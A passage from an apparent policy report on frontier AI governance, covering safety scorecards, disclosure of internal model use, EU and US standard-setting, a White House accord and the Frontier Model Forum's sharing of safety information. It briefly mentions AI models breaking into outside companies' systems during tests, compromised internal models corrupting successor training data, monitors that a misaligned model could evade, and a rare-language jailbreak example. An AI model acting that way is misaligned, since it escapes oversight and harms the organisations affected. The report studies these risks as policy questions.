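OpenAI's scores of 83% and 33% are compatible because the first measures public evidence of fairly modest pledges and the second measures a single document against nuclear-style risk management. The companies' order varies less than their scores, with Anthropic and OpenAI always ahead of Google and Meta. The order of Google and Meta depends on what the scorers read. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point above Google DeepMind because Meta's framework contains firmer commitments on modelling risks and monitoring released models. AI Lab Watch, a rating project that also considers safety research and model reports, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

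Agreement between the studies is also weaker confirmation than it seems, because the Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's list of indicators and drew on its evidence to grade safety frameworks. The Institute's own panel of experts did the grading, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. The Institute keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers cannot see how much the experts disagreed.

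### Promises to share information

A company's score for information sharing depends heavily on which document is reviewed. One of SaferAI's 65 criteria is whether a framework specifies what the company will share with other companies and governments, and with whom. Anthropic and G42 each got 90%, Amazon 75%, and Google DeepMind and NVIDIA 50%. The other seven companies got 25% or less, including OpenAI with 10%.

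Anthropic received its score for promising to notify a US government body if a model needed stronger protections than its second safety level requires. It also named the Frontier Model Forum and government AI safety institutes as possible recipients of worrying findings about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI mentioned working with governments and industry in its framework but did not specify what it would share.

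Yet in the White House study, only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with the government. Both had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. OpenAI has also joined the Forum's information-sharing agreement. Its 10% therefore reflects a gap in its framework, but is weak evidence of how much information it shares.

The information-sharing criterion barely affects the overall ranking. It makes up a third of the transparency score, which counts for 5% of the governance score, which counts for a quarter of the total. A company that went from 0% to 100% on sharing would raise its overall score by about 0.4 percentage points. The score on the individual criterion is therefore a better measure of information sharing than the overall score.

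Commitments to report incidents have changed more visibly. In its 2025 evidence, the Future of Life Institute found no framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI, though Anthropic and Google DeepMind made broader statements about telling governments when a model reached certain danger levels. By June 2026, Anthropic had published a description of how it detects incidents, decides whether they meet the legal definitions and reports them by the deadlines in California and EU law. The wording follows the legal requirements, which suggests the new laws prompted at least part of this change.

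In its survey answer for the 2026 index, OpenAI said it had no written requirement to notify any external body. This does not exempt the company from the law or mean that it was unprepared for incidents. In the earlier survey, it had described response plans and the ability to withdraw a model worldwide, which it had used after an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering.

The index's overall grade for information sharing covers much more than incidents. Its ten indicators include whether a company submitted a report to the G7's Hiroshima process and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, so a company could share every incident promptly and still lose marks for disagreeing with that call.

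### Models used inside companies

Some of the largest gaps concern information that no company publishes in a form outsiders can compare. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the use of model reports as uneven and observes that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. It also finds that emerging practices at AI companies often fit poorly with established risk management standards. Drafters therefore can't copy company practice into an existing standard and expect the result to be coherent.

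*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) examines what information is missing about the models that companies use themselves. It focuses on models that do sensitive work, such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining the company's computer systems, whether or not the public can also use them. A faulty or compromised model in one of these roles could insert weaknesses into code or corrupt the data that trains its successor. People outside the company might know nothing about it, because most outside scrutiny begins when a model is about to be released to the public.

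SB 53 already requires large developers to manage catastrophic risks from internal use and to send California a summary of their assessments every quarter. The EU code calls for a description of how a model has been and will be used, including its role in developing other models. But according to Charnock and colleagues, neither text specifies what information about internal use companies should disclose, and there is no standard procedure for disclosing it publicly.

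They propose a list of questions about capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance, and pick out four as the best place to start:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company watch for, and how will it respond to them?
- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of its public models?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What proportion of changes to the process for training frontier models does a human expert review, and how?

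Companies have published some details about how they use and oversee their own models. Anthropic disclosed that staff using Claude Mythos Preview became on average four times as productive, and that the company set aside 24 hours to test the model's alignment before wide internal use. OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents. Because each company chooses what to disclose, readers can't tell whose precautions are stronger.

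The current arrangement can also penalise openness. The Future of Life Institute reports that OpenAI's outside testing finished only after a period of broad internal use, and recommends that the company assess the risks of internal use beforehand. But OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its outside tests related to internal use. The others avoided this criticism because they did not disclose this information, and some of them may test just as late.

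### Reasons for keeping details private

Companies have reasonable arguments for withholding some of this information. Describing a monitoring system precisely could help an attacker or a misaligned model evade it. Disclosing how much computing power a company devotes to its internal models could reveal its research strategy and encourage rivals to speed up, much as a public warning does in Ding's model. The scorers accept part of this argument. Wang and colleagues concede that disclosing everything about how model weights are protected could undermine that protection, and the Future of Life Institute does not try to grade spending on protecting weights, because companies rarely disclose it.

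Security can't justify every omission, though. Amazon spends nearly three pages of its framework on security measures and names the encryption standards it uses, so Stelling and colleagues gave it 74% for such measures. xAI says only that it has implemented "appropriate" standards, and it scored zero. In the White House study, at least one company met each of the three indicators on weight security. If Amazon can safely name its encryption standards, other companies can probably say more than they do.

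For more sensitive details, Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing a summary and giving the full account to regulators or outside evaluators under confidentiality agreements. Companies could also delay publication until the information is less useful to competitors. These measures would address most of the risk from attackers and rivals, but they work less well against embarrassment, because a company with weak safeguards may not want a regulator to know about them either. METR has warned that pressure to publish could discourage companies from examining their own practices too closely.

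Charnock and colleagues expect most of the work and spending to come from setting up the reporting system, after which companies could reuse material from model reports and the quarterly summaries that state laws already require. They do not estimate how much staff time or money the system would take, so a drafter would still have to ask the companies.

Outsiders can learn more when companies let them examine the systems directly. A METR researcher spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. In 2026, according to Charnock and colleagues, METR also carried out the first review of internal-use risks to cover several companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google gave METR access to their most powerful in-house models for the review.

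## Who writes the standards

A practice that outside reviewers find in company documents becomes a rule only if someone writes it into a draft standard. In Europe, a committee that doesn't publish its membership drafts the AI Act's technical standards. In the United States, three leading AI companies plan to set up their own standards body, and six have signed a voluntary safety accord with the White House.

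### How the European committee works

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR. In June 2021 they created Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) to develop AI standards. The European Commission formally requested standards from them in 2023 and amended the request in 2025 to cover the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. These are AI systems for sensitive uses such as critical infrastructure, education and the courts.

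Standards are drafted in working groups, whose experts speak for themselves and their employers and try to reach consensus. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) quotes Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standard-setting for a long time. He said a group often begins with an empty page and an open call for contributions, so people who already have a policy "can set the frame". A company can therefore shape a standard without winning an argument, because its internal policy is the first text the others see.

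Once a draft is ready, it goes to public enquiry. Stakeholders in any member country can comment, even if they don't belong to their national standards body, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The national bodies also vote on the draft. Each decides its position in a national "mirror committee", which companies can join by paying the body's membership fee.

Seven European Commission officials had observer status on the committee when the Commission answered the European Ombudsman's questions about it. They explain the law to the drafters but do not write the text or vote on it. The Commission's main power is to decide, once the standard is finished, whether to give it legal effect. National governments and the European Parliament can still object.

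EU law also gives a place to four organisations that represent small businesses, consumers, environmental interests and workers. They can't vote, but some hold useful posts. Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads a group that tries to make the committee more inclusive.

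These organisations have little money for the work. EU grants to ETUC average €366,000 a year for all its standards activities, of which AI is only a part. OpenAI alone lists nine standards bodies and similar initiatives that it takes part in or helped to found.

### Counting the members

JTC 21's rules make it hard to find out who its members work for. A code of conduct bars participants from revealing each other's identity or affiliation without consent. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and the Commission told campaigners that it held no documents on the experts' affiliations.

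Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, got around this by searching LinkedIn for people who mentioned JTC 21. It added people whom other users' posts clearly described as participants, and a few from sources such as conference profiles. Of the 143 people it found, 54 represented corporations and 24 represented consultancies, together 55% of the total. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) came from civil society.

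The group is mainly worried about large technology companies, but by its count more than half of the corporate representatives came from European companies. Nearly a quarter, about 13 people, came from American companies, as many as civil society had. The American representatives were concentrated in a few companies, with four current employees each from Microsoft and IBM.

Corporate Europe Observatory acknowledges that its list is incomplete and that it could not confirm every person's membership. The Commission put the number of experts at more than 200 at the time, and ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) puts it at more than 300. Self-reporting may have biased the result, though the campaigners see no reason to think so. A consultant who sells advice on the AI Act has more reason than a civil servant to advertise a seat on the committee.

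However, in March 2025 the committee's inclusiveness group sent members a questionnaire, and the European Commission says the results show that civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts make up more than half of the committee. Only two months earlier, the Commission had told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry was still in the majority. The Commission cites the questionnaire without giving its response rate.

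The two counts may disagree less than they seem to. Without the consultants, the corporate share of the LinkedIn sample falls from 55% to 38%. If many consultants described themselves as independent in the questionnaire, both results could be roughly right, and whether industry has a majority would depend on whom the consultants work for, which they don't have to disclose. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources suspected that some large companies pay consultants to speak for them in countries where the companies have no office.

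Some national bodies publish lists of their mirror committees' members, which are better evidence than LinkedIn profiles. These committees also matter more, because the national bodies have the votes. The British committee has 89 members, of whom over half come from industry and only two from civil society. In the Netherlands, 30 of the 52 listed members come from industry. The French committee also has an industry majority, with 4% from civil society and 18% from research.

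### What a seat is worth

Membership lists do not distinguish a person who writes half a standard from one who never attends. An official active in one national committee estimated that about twenty people there keep track of the work and at most five write anything. If the active members are mostly company employees, as several interviewees believed, a headcount understates the industry's influence.

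A large company can also join the national bodies of several countries. One expert recalled seeing people from seven countries raise their hands to support similar positions, then realising that they all had the same line manager. Microsoft employees regularly headed at least three national delegations. A head of delegation has to present the position that the national committee agreed, but can still influence how the committee reaches it.

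A dispute over quality management shows more clearly what companies can achieve, because their aim is known. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. An expert who sat on both the European committee (JTC 21) and the international one described "a big push" from large American technology companies to use it for the AI Act. A Microsoft employee had edited the international standard and was also JTC 21's editor for the quality management item.

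Other experts objected that the international standard covers an organisation and its processes, while the AI Act regulates products. The standard also defines risk as risk to the organisation, whereas the Act is concerned with risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Critics feared that the standard's definition would let a company weigh harm to people's rights against its own profit.

The committee agreed to go through the text line by line, changing only what didn't fit the Act. The Commission also ruled that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirement. The resulting European standard, EN 18286, took legal effect in October 2026.

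The companies had an editor, a finished text and many experts, but they didn't get the international standard accepted unchanged. They may have kept much of its wording, since the committee agreed to align the texts wherever possible. Across JTC 21's programme, more than a third of the planned standards closely resembled international ones. Corporate Europe Observatory found a named editor for seven of those international standards, and six of the editors represented companies.

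A headcount also can't show how much of this influence was harmful. Company experts may have supplied the wording because they were the only people who had tried the procedure. An outsider would need to see each proposal, the objections to it and the reasons for the final choice to separate useful evidence from self-interest. But CEN and CENELEC keep their working documents confidential. The Commission defends this by arguing that drafts are not yet law and that releasing them would harm the two organisations' commercial interests.

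### Why the European standards ran late

The Commission originally wanted the standards in 2025, but the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001 delayed the start of work on quality management by more than a year. The AI Act was also the first law to use harmonised standards to protect fundamental rights. Earlier harmonised standards dealt with the safety of products such as toys and medical devices, and it is easier to agree on how to test whether a toy catches fire than on how much bias a hiring system may have.

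In February 2025, about a dozen Commission officials reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. Late that year, the committee received a new calendar with strict time limits for resolving comments. These limits speed up the work but favour organisations with enough staff to answer quickly.

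The delay mattered because the law's original timetable didn't depend on the standards. Providers of high-risk systems would have had to meet their duties without standards explaining how, and without the presumption of compliance. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had urged CEN and CENELEC to act and might issue guidance to fill the gaps. It stressed that any alternative had to be available before the duties applied. In 2026, the EU postponed the high-risk duties.

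Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected that large technology companies had deliberately slowed the committee down because they preferred to do the work at international level, where they have more influence. The postponement gave every provider of high-risk systems more time, which is a plausible motive, but it would have done so whatever had caused the delay. Small companies waiting for the standards faced the same uncertainty.

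The AI Act allows the Commission to write its own rules, called "common specifications", where standards are missing or inadequate. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so at that stage, but would reconsider if the finished standards were unsatisfactory.

### The drafting of the EU code

For general-purpose models, the Commission instead appointed chairs for the code of practice, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part, and the Commission received 430 written submissions.

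Model providers could also discuss the code with the chairs and vice-chairs in dedicated workshops, which other stakeholders did not attend. Corporate Europe Observatory concluded that the process was at least as friendly to industry as JTC 21, and expected the providers to do most of the work. It published this in January 2025, after the first draft but six months before the final code, so its view of the outcome was a forecast.

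The final code only partly fits the forecast. Stelling and colleagues found precedents for most of the safety measures in the third draft. That is consistent with providers having guided the text, but also with independent chairs having read the companies' public documents and picked out the better practices. Meta was eligible for the provider workshops but declined to sign the code, so at least one large company had privileged access and still did not get a text it was willing to accept.

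Comparing successive drafts can show that a clause became weaker, but not why. A provider's remark in a workshop, a written submission or the chairs' second thoughts could each have led to the same edit. Even if the providers' arguments were good, other stakeholders are at a disadvantage because they had no chance to answer points made in a meeting they could not attend.

### The American consortium

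In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, brings companies and other organisations together in the Artificial Intelligence Consortium, which took that name in May 2026. OpenAI is a member. NIST also commonly publishes draft guidance for public comment, so a company can contribute practical experience through the consortium and then comment on the draft, as anyone can.

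Companies have less reason to fight over the wording of NIST's guidance than over that of European standards, because following the guidance doesn't bring a presumption of compliance with a law like the AI Act. NIST's process can also leave a better record, since outsiders can compare a company's request with the final wording where NIST publishes the comments it receives. They would still have to guess at the effect of conversations inside NIST's consortium.

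NIST and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models, are both part of the Department of Commerce. OpenAI wants a stronger CAISI, with the expertise to evaluate frontier systems and support independent assessors. But in the second half of 2026, the leading companies also began planning a testing and standards organisation outside the government.

### A standards body run by the companies

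In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before release. His model was FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokerage firms. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), Hassabis argued that the industry should provide most of its funding, because the organisation would need excellent technical staff and a lot of computing power. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on the idea with Google and Anthropic.

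The three companies first wanted a body with federal oversight. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that this plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration. Meta and Nvidia seem to have contributed to this. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also publicly questioned new AI regulation.

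Counting committee members would miss this kind of influence, because Zuckerberg could object to the creation of a drafting committee without sitting on one.

On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies were going ahead with a safety organisation without government oversight. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, under the provisional name Standards Authority for Frontier AI. This departs from the FINRA model, because FINRA answers to a federal regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission.

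A detailed summary of the plan appears in 李 (2026), in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of The Information's reporting. The authority would have four main tasks:

- supporting outside tests of models before release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- specifying how companies should carry out the voluntary safety commitments they have already made
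- certifying independent auditors

The third task would address a weakness Wang and colleagues found in the 2023 White House commitments, which were often too vague to score. The fourth task could prevent companies from choosing unqualified auditors, if the authority is willing to reject an auditor its funders like.

The planners had not decided whether the authority should test models itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI. Some doubted that CAISI had the resources for increasingly complex tests and wanted more testing on top of what it did. The working group had discussed several well-known people as possible leaders, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice. Possible scientific advisers included METR's founder, Beth Barnes. Nobody had yet approached some of the people on the list.

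Membership was equally unsettled. The planners did not expect the first round of assessments to cover Meta or the many developers of open models, but the authority's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. The authority would set the benchmarks for deciding which models need assessment, so its founders would help determine both what the rules say and which of their competitors the rules cover.

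Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them and who could take part. Cohere has its own interest, since it competes with the three companies. Still, the founders have the usual incentive to favour strict rules that they already meet, and they know best which tests their models pass.

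How much this matters depends on the authority's powers, which Stan notes the plan doesn't set out. If the authority can only publish recommendations, a rival can ignore them, although customers or insurers might still demand compliance. If it can expel or fine members, it will have more effect on safety but also need better protection against abuse.

The new body would also overlap with the Frontier Model Forum, which Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft founded in 2023 with similar aims. One person who had worked with the Forum doubted that another organisation would solve the problem, and said that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public concern by creating a new institution.

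### The White House accord

Five days after the report about the authority, President Trump signed a two-page safety accord with Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Meta and Nvidia agreed to this voluntary accord soon after their chief executives had opposed a standards body or new regulation.

Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control. A company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they don't break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and a committee of independent board members receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices.

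The accord creates no legal duties. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and that its text leaves open the possibility of turning the steps into law later. Zuckerberg presented it as a first step. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center rejected the approach, arguing that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies can reduce the risks (quoted in Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

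The original accord had no dates, but on 3 December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some. Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company has committed to |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to check on the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
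| End of December 2026 | Publish a plan, with dates, for introducing technical safety controls |
| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet and review compliance |

Most of these commitments, such as hiring an auditor by the end of the year, are easier to check than the ones from 2023. But there is no deadline for finishing an audit, and The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) adds that the accord doesn't make clear what happens to a company that fails to comply.

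The order of the deadlines is another difficulty, because companies have to hire their auditors a month before they need to have the standards that an auditor would normally check them against. Each company also writes these standards for itself. Six auditors could all give favourable opinions based on different requirements, and a reader would not know which company was safest.

The planned authority could help with this by writing common requirements and certifying the auditors. But it may not exist until 2027, so the companies will probably have to choose their auditors without it. Their first contracts and internal standards may then influence the common standards, much as an existing company policy does when a JTC 21 working group has no draft to start from.

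The government may also come to rely more on industry bodies for its contact with the companies. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, reports that communication with the task force will now run through the Frontier Model Forum instead of separate channels for each company. If so, the government will get a joint answer more easily but will find it harder to notice when the companies disagree, which is often when they reveal the most.

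### The argument over industry drafting

Supporters of industry-led drafting can cite the European Commission, which argues that companies are the main users of harmonised standards and that turning legal requirements into technical ones takes people who know the technology. If legislators wrote the technical requirements themselves, the law would be longer and harder to update. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC criticises the way the EU uses standards but sees some advantage in leaving technical details to them. Industry funding is also attractive when testing a frontier model requires a lot of computing power.

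The critics' best argument is that many of the decisions aren't technical. Under the AI Act, the risk that remains after a company has taken precautions must be "acceptable", and somebody has to decide what that means. Knowing how a model works doesn't qualify an engineer to decide how much discrimination a job applicant should tolerate. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, concluded that neither the Act nor its standards were likely to answer such questions. Most of the experts it consulted also thought civil society faced prohibitive barriers to taking part, including the time required and the complexity of the process.

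In the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, Karen Yeung and her colleague Shaw propose that the European Commission take charge of standards for politically contested digital products by issuing common specifications. This would make an elected or publicly accountable institution responsible for the difficult choices, but Commission officials would still need evidence from companies on whether a test works and what it costs.

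The two sides are partly arguing about different clauses. Companies are well placed to explain how to run a test, how often it fails and how long it takes. They have a much weaker claim to decide what failure rate the public should accept. Drafters could use companies' knowledge for the first kind of question and leave the second to a public authority, although the two are hard to separate in practice. For instance, a requirement to test a model for ten hours looks technical, but it also affects how many dangerous models pass.

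This makes the power to reject a draft at least as important as the number of seats. In the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, experts from outside the large companies objected and the Commission backed them with a ruling. Civil society participants told Corporate Europe Observatory that they improve the texts in the working groups despite their small numbers. The planned American authority has no equivalent of the Commission. Unless its founders add one, companies left out of the drafting will be able to complain about a standard, but nobody outside the authority will be able to reject it.

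## Private exchange of safety information between AI companies

The planned American standards authority would set rules for reporting incidents, but six large AI developers already exchange safety information privately through the Frontier Model Forum. Almost all the public evidence of what they share comes from the Forum itself.

### How the agreement works

When the Frontier Model Forum launched in July 2023, its founders asked it to build a trusted channel for safety information. This mandate, which the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* restates, covered industry, government and civil society. The Forum started on a smaller scale by briefing researchers at member companies on findings that another member was publishing anyway, including several jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards) from Anthropic and OpenAI's threat reports.

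The Forum also spent about a year with the companies' experts and lawyers, deciding what members could share and which legal protections they needed. By 28 March 2025 every member had signed a voluntary agreement, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They can share three categories of information:

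- **Vulnerabilities** are weaknesses in a frontier model that people could exploit, such as jailbreaks or ways of corrupting its training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including details of who is behind them and how they work.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

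A member of the Frontier Model Forum that discovers a vulnerability may tell the other members, although the Forum's descriptions mention no duty to do so. For example, a company might find that translating a dangerous request into a rare language gets it past the model's safeguards. The companies that receive the warning may use it only for the nine purposes the Forum lists.

| Permitted use | What a recipient may do with the information |
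|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve threat detection and build profiles of attackers |
| Safe development of models | Adjust safety training, for example with synthetic data that fixes a known gap |
| Incident response | Prepare procedures and countermeasures for specific threats |
| Model evaluations | Design tests that look for safety and security risks |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known methods of attack |
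| Safety research | Advance research, including independent evaluations |
| Safety guidance development | Update internal policies, governance and compliance procedures |
| Monitoring and detection systems | Spot unusual behaviour, unauthorised access or misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix weaknesses in its own systems |

A company that received the warning about rare languages could test its own model, train it to resist the trick and search its logs for people who had already tried it. The limits on use are harder to apply to capabilities of concern. If a company learns that a rival's model can run a long hacking operation alone, it can promise not to exploit this commercially, but its executives will still know it when they decide how fast to develop their next model. Ding's model of safety warnings describes the same problem.

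Writing public standards isn't among the nine uses. The closest is safety guidance development, which seems to cover only a company's own policies and procedures. An employee who learned about a better test from a rival might therefore have to keep quiet about it in a drafting committee. The Frontier Model Forum can pass on some lessons itself, since it writes guidance and comments on government drafts. Its *Publications* page lists, for example, a September 2025 comment on NIST's outline for a testing standard.

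The Forum says its legal and technical arrangements protect members' intellectual property and ensure compliance with antitrust law. The limits on use probably help with both, because they stop recipients from putting a rival's techniques into their products and make the exchange look less like commercial coordination. But as of September 2026, the Forum's publication list doesn't include the agreement, so outsiders can't check whether lawyers screen what members send, or what happens to a company that misuses what it receives.

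These protections have not removed all legal doubt. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, told a congressional subcommittee in June 2026 that companies needed clear guidance on what antitrust and export control law allows them to share, and on when the government might have to disclose sensitive information they volunteer (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*).

### What came of it

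The Frontier Model Forum announced in its February 2026 *Progress Update* that members had exchanged information in the agreed categories, including security vulnerabilities, repositories of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts, requests that could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. A question about how a virus spreads could come from a student or a terrorist, so a company has to decide how much detail its model should give. Companies that compare their answers can find out where one of them is unusually permissive.

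In May the Forum also reported safety improvements, but it did not say in either account how many items were shared, how many members contributed, how quickly warnings arrived or how many fixes followed. A repository of jailbreaks could therefore be very small, or come almost entirely from one member. Meserole told Congress about more than $10 million in funding for security research and evaluations, but that figure doesn't measure the exchange.

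The Forum also planned a pilot to extend voluntary sharing to non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers. In May it was still working on this expansion, and its September publication list contained no announcement that the pilot had begun.

The list also contained nothing about the 2026 break-ins, in which models under test entered outside companies' systems. Members may have warned each other privately, but the Forum has published no evidence that they used the agreement. Such events also don't fit neatly into the three categories. A model's ability to break into a company is a capability of concern, but other developers might learn most from a mistake in how the tester set up the experiment, which isn't clearly a flaw in the model or a threat to it.

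The Forum's most substantial newer publication is a scale for rating cyber jailbreaks. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, compares it to CVSS, the scoring system security teams use for software vulnerabilities. Assessors score a jailbreak on how much capability it unlocks, how wide a range of tasks it works for, how easy it is to deploy and how easy it is to discover, then combine the scores into a tier. With a shared scale, two companies can agree on which jailbreaks to fix first.

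Company practice preceded this scale too. Anthropic published its own draft earlier in 2026, noting that there was no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* includes supportive statements from every member except Meta, though Meta's absence doesn't prove it objects. The Forum still has to test whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings, and whether higher ratings mean greater danger. Anyone can comment on the first version until 21 December 2026, so outsiders have more influence over this document than over anything else the exchange has produced.

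### Safety or commercial protection?

In April 2026, Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share information about Chinese competitors that copied their models' outputs. Two days later, the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, described the arrangement as a plan the companies had announced and welcomed it as a defence against industrial espionage (*The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft*, 2026).

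The copying works through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher". Companies often distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) is about outsiders who covertly distill a developer's model, usually in breach of its terms of use. They might send the model thousands of difficult science problems, ask for its reasoning and train their own model on the replies. They can also ask it to grade other models' answers and explain the grades.

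The safety argument is that the student learns the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. For example, a copy of a model that can write malicious software but refuses to may write it when asked. Meserole told Congress that hackers linked to foreign states could use better domestic models against the United States, and that criminals anywhere could use a copied model if its developer released it openly. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* adds possible military uses and argues that industry's defences are necessary but not enough without government action.

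Companies also have a commercial reason to stop competitors from acquiring expensive abilities cheaply. Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that researchers' use of distillation is largely accepted, as long as they don't try to compete commercially with the company whose model they use. That norm is based on competition and has little to do with danger. A careful start-up that distilled a harmless translation model for sale would break it but pose almost no risk to public safety.

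Both motives are probably real, and the balance depends on what the companies share. Warnings about attempts to extract hacking skills fit the safety argument well. The Forum's brief has a much broader list of abilities at risk, which includes mathematical reasoning and image processing. It links mathematical and scientific reasoning to research relevant to chemical and biological weapons, but by that standard almost any valuable ability would be a safety matter.

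Mistakes could also harm users. The Forum acknowledges that people use all the methods it describes for innocent reasons, which makes copying hard to detect. If three companies act on the same mistaken warning, a researcher could lose access to all their models. Competitors that jointly shut out a customer may also face antitrust questions, and Meserole said legal guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

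The episode is weak evidence that companies will share their own failures. A company that reports an attempt to copy its model admits no wrongdoing and helps its partners against a common competitor. The company has much less to gain from telling its partners that its safeguards failed during an attack on a hospital.

### A dedicated centre for AI

Companies in several American industries warn each other about cyberattacks through information sharing and analysis centres (ISACs). The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an ISAC for AI, led by the Department of Homeland Security. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted also wanted dedicated systems for sharing threat intelligence, incident reports and security lessons among AI companies, other industries and government. They ranked this second for importance but sixth for cost-effectiveness.

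Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI laboratories. The paper discloses that some of its recommendations, such as standards for security testing, could expand Irregular's market, but it doesn't give information sharing as an example. It also calls for governments to give AI companies classified intelligence about threats, which the Forum's members couldn't obtain from each other.

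Meserole advised Congress to strengthen existing channels before creating new ones. Companies already talk to CAISI, the government's testing body, and he argued that building on trusted relationships would be faster than starting a new institution. The Forum's history supports his argument, since it took 20 months to get from its mandate to a signed agreement among only six companies. But he runs one of the existing channels, and a new centre could compete with it.

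The two kinds of channel could serve different organisations. A water company needs to know that criminals have started using AI to find a certain weakness in its control systems, and how to fix it. It doesn't need details of the jailbreak the criminals used, but the developer of another model does. A centre could send warnings about weaknesses to thousands of organisations while a smaller group of developers exchanged details of jailbreaks, provided that somebody had the job of passing warnings between the centre and the developers.

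### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, governments and companies signed a declaration known as the Paris Call at a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron. The full text, in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), calls rapid alert systems "essential" to preventing risks from spreading, but its commitments are softer. The signatories "recognize the value" of sharing timely information, including between companies, about serious cyber incidents, loss of control over AI and early signs of serious harm. They also recognise the value of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help and what it might cover.

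The declaration therefore doesn't create an alert system. It sets no deadline for creating one and doesn't specify who would run it, which events would trigger an alert or how quickly a company would have to send it. The signatories made a firmer promise about test results, agreeing to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format. Published findings could help drafters more than private alerts would, because drafters could read them.

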